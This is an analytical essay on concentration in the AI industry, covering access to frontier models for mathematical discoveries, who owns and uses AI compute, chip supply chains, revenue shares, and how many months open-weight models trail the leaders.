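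OpenAI's executives told reporters that the search cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion tokens used for all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. About 130 billion of them went into Navier–Stokes, which would cost $6.5 million at that price, an amount few university departments could spend on one question.

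The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October cost far less to produce. According to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026), OpenAI gave the same model about 4,000 problems, and the papers fall into 372 families of results. If each family answers one problem, the model succeeded about 9% of the time. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average compute at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Many academics could have paid for that much compute, but nobody outside the company could buy access to the model.

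The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a group of nine mathematicians including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, had warned OpenAI about this a week earlier. The group formed after OpenAI approached some of its members, and its members are unpaid. It asked companies to stop testing hard problems on private models, because the practice "risks creating a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field".

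### Discoveries that outsiders shared in

Other results involved people outside the companies, though often with a company's help. On 5 October the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. 3SUM is the problem of finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero, and APSP is the problem of finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network of n points. Theorists had assumed that no method could do much better than n² steps for 3SUM and n³ for APSP. The paper lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model found the proof, and the two theorists simplified and strengthened it.

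For a list of a billion numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 cuts the steps by less than 2%, ignoring other overhead. This makes little practical difference, but other researchers had based many results on the old assumptions. Improving the proof took specialists, but because the model was Anthropic's, Alman and Vassilevska Williams could contribute only once the company involved them.

In July Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, the attack effectively halves the strength of the key, and finding it took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in tokens. So one person can now do this kind of work if someone pays for the tokens and Anthropic grants access to the model.

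The discovery of a new enzyme system in September was more contentious. About 950 Claude agents searched a database of genetic sequences for 21 hours and found, in viruses that infect bacteria, an unknown system with repeating sequences like those of CRISPR, the basis of a gene-editing tool. Human scientists did all the laboratory work and had not yet determined the system's function, Torres reports. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

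The Navier–Stokes proof led to a similar dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex, mainly with the public model GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI started its own search after hearing a rumour that it later traced to the pair. The company acknowledges that they were first to solve one of the problems, the motion of a fluid without viscosity under an external force. It denies that its staff or agents saw their work, but says it cannot rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage" helped to improve its models.

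Buckmaster and Alpöge had shown that people can make a major discovery largely with commercially available models. But Willison warns that a rumour of an unpublished solution may now be enough to make someone spend millions of dollars to get there first. An outsider with a good idea about AI would face the same risk. Williams reports, however, that Buckmaster and Alpöge went on to announce a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's on 20 November.

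### The Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge settled two more famous problems with Claude. In July he posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. This 1939 conjecture says that it is always possible to work backwards from the outputs of a set of polynomial formulas to the inputs if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. In Alpöge's example the determinant is always −2, but three different inputs give the same output, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026).

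Other people could check the result almost immediately. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) published an independent computer check on 20 July in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that Alpöge credited Claude Fable with work leading to the example and Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, with prompting the question. Anthropic had put Claude Fable 5 on general sale the month before, so an outsider could probably have made the same discovery. However, Alpöge had spent a decade using algorithms on problems of this kind, and very few subscribers have that experience.

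On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which he chose two ideas from a simpler setting and steered the work towards the right way of combining them, and Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end.

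It is unclear which version of Claude he used, which matters for the question of access. The cost of generating the final text need not have been a barrier. At ten tokens a line, its 17 million lines would come to 170 million tokens, or about $8,500 at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The search for the proof must have cost more, perhaps far more.

Publication also played a part. Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI released on 6 October and reaches a more general form of the hypothesis on 16 November. One leader's discovery helped an employee of another, and anyone else could have read it too. Experts outside the companies had also worked through an AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

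Alessandro Maria Masullo, an outsider working without AI, had shared a draft proof of more than 900 pages with other mathematicians months earlier, but he says it still has many problems.

### From mathematics to AI research

None of these results makes a language model better. They support the fourth view only if models that are good at mathematics are also good at AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety, thinks they will be. He argues, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that the methods behind the Riemann proof should work for anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI.

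Williams is less sure. He notes that the Riemann proof resembles the mathematical optimisation that goes into better models, but that a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. AI research seems to fall between mathematics and wedding planning. It has clear tests, such as a model's error in predicting text, but they are slow and expensive. A computer can check many proofs in the time it takes to train one small model.

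### Renting the leaders' models

A follower can pay to use a leader's public model instead of relying on its own AI. That may put it closer to 1.9 than to 1.6 in the table above, in which case its lag would hardly grow. Some academics don't even have to pay, since OpenAI is giving 100,000 of them free access to its most advanced ChatGPT models.

A follower that rents AI researchers pays the market price, while the leader pays only the running cost. At the invented prices from earlier ($2 to provide a unit, $4 to buy it), the leader gets twice as many AI researchers for its money. The follower also has to put its unpublished ideas into a competitor's product. Axios treats this as a question of trust for all science done with AI, and the disputes with Buckmaster and the Copenhagen team suggest that a company's denial may not settle that question. A laboratory working on a rival to the transformer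 would have even more reason to worry. It could use an open-weight model on its own machines, but that model would usually be weaker.

### How long the leaders hold models back

The wait for a restricted model has usually been short. GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September, about five weeks after OpenAI published the ten results from its internal version. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that a limited set of organisations would get access first, and all paying users within days. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April because of its hacking ability, and launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June.

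The model behind the 722 manuscripts may have taken longer to reach the public. OpenAI said in October that it was working to release the model responsibly. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, may or may not be a version of that model. If it is, the public got access about ten weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement.

Even a short wait for newer AI sets a company back more as research accelerates. In the example where both companies speed up, research speed grows by about 10% a month, so a company using AI that is five weeks out of date works about 11% more slowly than it would with current AI. If its AI is two months out of date, it works 18% more slowly. At today's pace, which is presumably slower, the loss would be smaller.

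Some restrictions also remain after a model's launch. Claude Fable 5 came with safeguards that sent certain requests to a weaker model. Researchers in subjects the safeguards restrict as dangerous, such as computer security, may therefore have to keep asking for special access to models that other customers can rent.

A leader can also choose to slow down. After the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI wrote that building AI that people can control "may require more deliberate choices about the pace of progress". A company that slowed its research for this reason would give followers time to catch up, unless it kept its best model to itself in the meantime.

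### If experiments are the bottleneck

AI may soon produce more ideas than anyone can test. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that training a model from scratch takes months and that improving algorithms often requires expensive experiments. They think there are possible workarounds, so AI could still improve itself in a runaway loop. If the workarounds fail, better AI researchers will speed up the leaders less than this view predicts. That would help followers, but the leaders would still have an advantage because they have more chips to run experiments on.

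## How concentrated computing power, models and sales are

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they experiment on. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. The list of companies that own the world's AI compute therefore differs a lot from the list of those that use it, and the list of those that earn money from AI differs from both.

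Concentration of compute matters most for breakthroughs in the sense of first demonstrations at scale, because those need the most chips.

### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI estimates that five US hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the total, most of it in TPUs, the chips it designs itself. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

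Economists often sum up concentration in a single number, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. They take each company's percentage share of the market, square it and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten companies of equal size score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring gives the largest companies most of the weight. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

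The computing power figures below for the five hyperscalers are Epoch AI's, as reported in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). The figures for CoreWeave and xAI come directly from Epoch AI. The world total is about 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 25% | 625 |
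| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1 | 5% | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.25% | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.75% | 8 |
| Everyone else | 4.35 | 21.75% | 0 to 60 |

The last row assumes that no other owner is larger than xAI. The index comes to about 1,300, which is roughly what eight equal owners would produce and well below the American threshold. It is this low, even though five companies own 71% of the industry's main input, because none of them dominates.

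The index probably understates concentration among the companies that rent chips to developers. Meta has no cloud business, and Google keeps about half of its AI compute for itself. The three largest providers had 74% of the overall cloud market in 2023. Even if they had split that equally, their shares alone would give an index above 1,800.

### How firm the ownership figures are

No company publishes a full list of its chips, so Epoch estimates how many each manufacturer sold, mainly from the manufacturer's revenue and average prices, and then divides them among the buyers. It assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, which designs them. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch uses analysts' estimates to divide that half. For 2025, it attributes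 21% of Nvidia's data-centre sales to Microsoft, about 13% to Meta, about 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle.

Epoch checks these shares against what the companies say they spend. Analysts had put Meta at 11% for 2024. Keeping that share for 2025 would have meant that Nvidia's part of Meta's total investment fell while Meta was rushing to build AI data centres, so Epoch raised the figure. Epoch also allows for the 5–10% discount that large buyers get on Nvidia servers, which gives them only 3–6% more chips per dollar than the average buyer.

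These estimates have wide margins of error. Google's TPUs, for instance, could total anywhere from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Chips rated as equal in H100-equivalents can also perform quite differently on real workloads.

Epoch AI's newsletter gives a lower share for the five hyperscalers, about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The difference probably comes from an error that Epoch AI (2026) corrected on 15 April. Some of Oracle's chips had been counted both under Oracle and under "Other", which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents. The five companies' 14.25 million H100-equivalents are 71% of the corrected total of 20 million, but 68% of the earlier 21 million. Epoch does not itself attribute the lower share to this error, but the arithmetic fits, and 71% is the better estimate.

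China's share is less certain. The 5% figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch later estimated at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Including them would raise Chinese companies' share to between 6.5% and 13%. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an October 2026 estimate in the same range, based on customs records, that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in China and 72% in the United States. These figures count chips by location, so they exclude the chips that some Chinese companies rent abroad.

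The rise from 63% to 71% took less than two years, but it may not continue. In the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia's sales grew fastest among customers outside the top five. Nvidia also invests in smaller cloud companies, partly to keep a few powerful buyers from dominating its market.

### Who uses it

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. In September Epoch AI followed this with a figure for each developer:

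| Developer, end of 2025 | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five medians add up to 6.1 million. The five developers' share depends on how many of the 20 million chips sold were already running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and the share is 51%, although a longer delay would also reduce the figures for Google and Meta. The five developers therefore probably used under half of the running chips.

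Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the numbers were obtained, and some are more reliable than others. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch converted this into a number of chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill gave 1.64 million chips, close to the figure in the table.

The figure for Anthropic relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. A competitor's estimate is not ideal evidence, and Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain why the gap in spending was larger than the gap in capacity.

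For Google DeepMind, Epoch had to guess how Google divides its chips. It assumes that about 69% of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were running, half of them for the cloud business and half for Google itself. It then gives DeepMind 35% of the cloud half, for customers who use Google's Gemini models, and 57% of the other half:

5 million × 0.69 × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) = 1.6 million

The two percentages for DeepMind are largely guesswork, so its range is wide. But even the company that owns the most AI compute probably uses less than half of it for its leading models. Much of the rest goes to cloud customers and to the systems that select advertisements and videos. Meta also uses about half of its chips for such systems.

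Epoch can only suggest who uses the remaining compute. Likely users include smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models for customers, and developers of AI for images, biology and robotics. So at the end of 2025, an outsider with enough money could in principle have rented a lot of compute, but long contracts tied up much of it. The hourly price of renting a chip then rose about 30% in early 2026.

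Renting can also move compute towards the leaders. In spring 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. xAI had built Colossus to train its own models.

Some companies that use AI chips are also starting to own them. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs to own, and was expecting a gigawatt of them in 2026. That is about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than all the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

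### Whether two companies will soon use most of it

OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. In its May newsletter, Epoch worked out what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic together began with 20% of the total and these rates continued. After t years their share would be

share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

At these rates, the share grows by a third each year, doubling in about 2.4 years and reaching 84% after five. It would pass 100% in the middle of the sixth year, so the rates cannot last that long. Epoch calls the calculation a "naïve illustration".

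In August 2026, Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that Anthropic and OpenAI would control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 was for those two companies, and that they would take 40–50% of the new compute in 2027.

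The two forecasts turn out to be nearly the same. If the two companies' compute grows fourfold each year from a share of 20% at the end of 2025, and the world's grows threefold, their share of each year's new compute follows:

| Year | Share of new compute, at Epoch's rates | Share of new compute, Dylan Patel | Share of all compute at year's end, at Epoch's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30% | about a third | 27% |
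| 2027 | 40% | 40–50% | 36% |
| 2028 | 53% | 70–80% in the most aggressive case | 47% |

A company's share of total computing power rises more slowly than its share of new chips, because older chips are still running. Based on Dylan Patel's figures for 2026 and 2027, the two companies would need about 55% of the new compute in 2028 to have half of the total at the end of that year. The forecasts therefore differ by a few percentage points, which is less than the word "most" suggests.

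Both depend heavily on growth rates that have held for only two or three years. Epoch's more recent data show the compute in newly sold chips growing 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total compute grew at that rate and the two companies' compute kept quadrupling each year, their share would double in a year and a half. If their growth slowed to tripling, doubling their share would take almost four years.

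So far Anthropic's spending fits the faster path. According to Sacra, a research firm that profiles technology companies, Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, 4.3 times as much as a year earlier.

OpenAI's own plans are below the highest version of the forecast. Dwarkesh Patel extrapolated a tripling of each company's power and got more than 100 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic together by the end of 2028, which even Dylan Patel thought would be hard to reach. Kim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI told investors in a memo it was planning 30 gigawatts by 2030. In the same memo, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic would have 7–8 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Epoch interprets OpenAI's own "low double-digit" target for that date as about 12 gigawatts, which would bring the two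 companies' total to roughly 20. Dylan Patel's numbers imply more than 30 by then, though Anthropic has signed several large contracts since the memo.

Price also limits how much computing power the leaders can take. A year's use of a megawatt of AI chips costs about $10–15 million, and Dylan Patel says that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. But anyone can download the weights of a Kimi model, run it on rented chips and make a profit at that price, so open-weight models set a minimum price for compute. To take 70% or more of the new supply, the leaders would have to outbid everyone who makes money this way, and Patel thinks they might have to pay $25–50 million a megawatt.

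In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter. Anthropic blamed the decline mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute.

Governments could slow both companies down too, by restricting data centres or delaying the release of their best models. Patel points out that a company that can't sell its best model earns less per megawatt and so is less able to outbid others.

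Once the two companies had most of the world's compute, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's total. Epoch calculates that for it to keep quadrupling, the whole industry's investment would have to more than double every year from about $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks that would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

### The companies that supply the chips

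Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors in 2023, according to the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*. That share alone adds 8,100 to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration with a maximum of 10,000. But the 90% figure leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, such as Google's TPUs. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold the equivalent of about 13 million H100s, or 65% of all AI compute. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's manufacturing partner Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, twice as many as in the quarter before.

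There is less choice further up the supply chain. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), almost all AI compute runs on chips made by a single Taiwanese company, TSMC. It makes chips for Nvidia and most of Nvidia's competitors, so a developer that switches away from Nvidia usually still depends on TSMC. The most advanced chip factories need machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it gets their mirrors from the German firm Carl Zeiss.

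The mirrors are an example of how a small supplier can hold back a huge industry. Dwarkesh Patel estimated that about $6 billion of investment in a chip factory is enough to produce a gigawatt of AI chips every year. Over five years, the first year's chips would run for five years, the second year's for four, and so on, for a total of 15 gigawatt-years. At his figure of $100 billion a year for each gigawatt, the chips would bring in $1.5 trillion. At Dylan Patel's figure of $50 billion, they would bring in half that. Both totals are so much larger than the investment that one would expect someone to pay for more mirrors.

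Dylan Patel says that signs of rising demand take years to reach the suppliers furthest up the chain. Early in 2026, he says, Zeiss did not expect to need enough mirrors for 100 of these machines a year by 2030. By August it did, but he still thought the number should be higher. He doubts that the AI companies will pay for the expansion in the next few years, because they are spending all their money on chips and data centres.

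Memory is also a bottleneck, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the memory AI chips need. Patel says these companies have raised prices quickly while TSMC has raised them slowly, and that they now earn far more from AI than TSMC does.

When these suppliers' products are scarce, the leaders and the hyperscalers have an advantage over outsiders because they can currently pay the most. But a supplier with few competitors can also raise its prices until it takes much of the leaders' profit, leaving them less money for the next training run. None of the suppliers has an obvious reason to want only one or two large customers.

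### Who makes the models

Companies made over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Academic groups and governments made very few. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* counts 59 notable models from the United States and 35 from China, while press reports on the institute's index give about 50 and 30.

Counts for individual developers are available only second-hand. Data Party THU, in *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, lists 19 models from OpenAI, 12 from Google, 11 from Alibaba and 7 from Anthropic. Together, these four developers account for 55% of the models in its country totals. The number of models a developer releases is a poor guide to who has the best one. Alibaba released more than Anthropic, but Anthropic's models ranked higher.

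The OECD places a model on its "AI Economic Frontier" if no cheaper model is as good. The number of developers with at least one such model has risen from 2 to 8 in three years, and a model usually stays on the frontier for only a few months. From January 2024 to April 2026, the number of developers of language models for cognitive tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47.

These figures are good evidence of competition, but not all of that competition is among the most capable models. A small, cheap model can be on the frontier because nothing else at its price is better, even if a dozen expensive models outperform it. Eight developers can therefore be on the frontier even if only two or three make the most capable models.

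The best model changes more often than the company that makes it. For example, Anthropic made both the model that led the Artificial Analysis index in late October 2026 and the one that led it in mid-November. The leading country's position has been less secure. Anthropic's best model was 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, but Quartz reports that the lead had switched repeatedly between American and Chinese models since DeepSeek briefly matched the American ones in February 2025.

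Chinese developers got this close with very little compute. Dylan Patel estimates that the leading Chinese laboratories have 100–200 megawatts each, apart from ByteDance, which has significantly more. He expects Anthropic to have over 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026, at least 25 times as much as any of them except ByteDance.

The gap in models is smaller than the gap in compute partly because the final training run is fairly small. According to Patel, pre-training Anthropic's Mythos took less than 200 megawatts for about two months. At the efficiency of OpenAI's chips, that is around 180,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1% of the world's total at the end of 2025. A Chinese laboratory could just about manage such a run if it stopped nearly everything else, but it couldn't match the other gigawatts that the leader uses for experiments and customers.

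### Revenue and prices

Sales are more concentrated than the ownership of compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at over $40 billion a year in August and Anthropic's at $65 billion a year at the end of July, both extrapolated from recent months. One estimate put the whole generative AI industry's revenue at about $175 billion a year in June, which would give the two companies 60% of it.

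The figures are from different months, and the industry was growing fast. If its total had reached $200 billion by August, the two companies' share would be a little over half. Their shares alone add roughly 1,450 to 1,900 points to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. So the market for generative AI is already close to or above the American threshold, while ownership of compute is well below it.

The two companies also count sales differently. Many customers buy Claude or GPT models through a cloud provider. Anthropic books the full price of such a sale, while OpenAI books only the part that the provider passes on. Until OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their agreement in April 2026, a $100 sale of an OpenAI model through Microsoft added only $20 to OpenAI's revenue. Sales through cloud providers made up about $1 billion of Anthropic's $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025. If the proportion was the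 same in July 2026, leaving out these sales would reduce Anthropic's $65 billion to about $50 billion, still more than OpenAI's figure.

Other specialised developers are much smaller. xAI (before SpaceX bought it), Mistral and the Chinese laboratories were each earning less than $1 billion a year in late 2025 or 2026.

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue within a few months in 2026. At the start of the year it had $9 billion of the $30 billion a year that the two companies earned together, and by August it had $65 billion of $105 billion. Such a quick change is hard to reconcile with the idea that early entrants keep their customers. However, Anthropic was already a leading company, and it was founded by former OpenAI staff.

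The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. Customers' bills have not necessarily shrunk, because an AI agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot. If the price per token falls to a fifth and an agent needs twenty times as many tokens for a job, the job costs four times as much.

Prices can fall because running a model has become cheaper, so falling prices don't prove that competition is strong. Dylan Patel says that OpenAI lost money on every use of GPT-4 in its early days, even before counting the cost of development, and that a leading developer now earns several times what it pays for the chips. If he is right, the leaders' margins widened while the price index was falling, so competition has not forced them to pass all their savings on to customers.

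Customers seem willing to change models. The OECD cites research by Demirer and colleagues which found that models on the frontier were often replaced, including those of large technology companies and specialised laboratories. Price differences shifted only part of the demand on OpenRouter, so quality seems to matter more than price when customers choose a model. That would favour outsiders who can make a better model over those who offer a similar one for less.

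The OECD concludes that companies still compete hard over models, but that the supply of chips, cloud services, data and skills is concentrated and likely to become more so. This contrast holds, but the OECD's market shares for Nvidia and the cloud providers date from 2023, and the revenue figures show that model sales are also quite concentrated. The OECD worries most that companies that control these inputs will use them to decide who can compete, for example by giving some developers better prices or by offering the most capable models only to selected customers.

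Most of the large cloud providers also make their own models, which gives them a motive to withhold computing power from competitors. Yet in 2026 Google, which owned the most computing power, was selling chips to Anthropic, whose models outranked Google's. The five largest US technology companies were on course to invest $660 billion that year, up from $400 billion in 2025, and they need customers for the capacity they build. As long as renting chips to competitors is more profitable than keeping them for their own use, concentrated ownership does not by itself exclude competitors that can afford the rent.

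## How long others take to match a leading model

Lags like the 64 days between Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are the most direct evidence of how long a leader keeps its advantage. They are evidence about breakthroughs only in the sense of first demonstrations at scale, because a follower can match a score without having come up with the idea behind it.

### Measuring the lag

The basic method is to find the first closed model that scored at least as high as an open-weight model on the same tests, and count the days between the two. Raschka, who counts from the day the weights became public, found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Kimi K3 was 95.

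A lag grows by one day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro's had grown from 64 days to 93 by 3 December. If a follower brings out a new model every T months, and each one arrives L months behind, then

average lag = L + T ÷ 2

Kimi K3 arrived about three months behind the leading model, and Moonshot's major models come about six months apart. If Moonshot were the only follower, the lag would grow from three months at each release to nine months just before the next, averaging six. Analysts could therefore correctly report a lag of either three or six months for the same company, depending on whether they measure it at release or average it over time.

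Epoch AI repeated the comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. On average, open models were four months and 8 points behind closed ones. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch redrew its test results at random many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open model as matching a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the redraws.

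That rule is lenient. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. By score alone, Kimi was at least five months behind, but its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159, so the two models could be counted as level. When Epoch required the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Six months is probably the better figure, because 8 points is also the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

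Other estimates cover narrower skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its hacking tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which models reason about furniture assembly from 60 photos of half-built IKEA pieces.

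| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models since January 2023, general index | 3 months (7 points) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models of 2026, general index | 4 months (8 points), or 6 under the stricter rule |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task that models can finish | 4.4 months |
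| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo, general index | 177 days |

A given lag matters more the faster the leaders improve. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months means their task length is 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74 times that of the models behind them.

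### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lag differ partly because analysts stop counting at different points. For hacking, AISI counts from one model's release to the other's, while Epoch counts up to October, which makes the lag look as if it grew between summer and autumn. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report the scores behind Epoch's figure. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, in April). Cloutier and colleagues wrote about GLM-5.3 on 21 August, so it came out at most five and a half months after GPT-5.4. Counted from release to release, the two estimates nearly agree. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

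The measured lag also depends on the choice of tasks. AISI used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and gave each model five attempts. On these, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. AISI also built simulated networks that a model has to break into from start to finish. One of them takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. On this network, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been among the best at hacking even at release.

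So open models may be further behind on long jobs than on short ones. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model that stalls may lack hacking skill or may have lost track of a long plan.

Mozilla found the same unevenness outside security. Kimi K3 entered a ranking of website code in first place, but on professional knowledge work it was 92 points behind Claude Fable 5. Under the leaderboard's formula, that gap means graders would prefer Fable's work 63% of the time. Mantell and Stewart report that in Epoch's office, open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, which the closed models did best.

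Public tests probably make open models look closer to the leading models than they are. An analysis of 17 tests in 2026 found a lag of four to six months on the nine with public questions and eight to ten months on the eight with private questions. This is probably because developers of open models train more on the kinds of questions in public tests, on purpose or by accident. Problems with the private tests may explain part of the difference. To keep the questions private, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Some of the private tests have also partly leaked to developers of closed models, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

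Release dates understate the leaders' head start. Ergo matched Claude Fable 5, but its lag would be about two months longer if counted from the restricted Mythos Preview. Followers also hold models back, though usually for less time. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro online twelve days before it published the weights, so its lag was 52 days counting to the online release and 64 counting to the weights. If the leaders hold back their best models for longer, the measured lag will shrink even as the real lag grows.

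The lag also depends on which followers one counts. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. That is longer than the three months Epoch found for open-weight models over roughly the same period, probably because the best open models before mid-2024 were not Chinese. Epoch also found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. In the Stanford index, as Quartz reported it, the lead switched between the two countries, so which country leads also depends on the measure.

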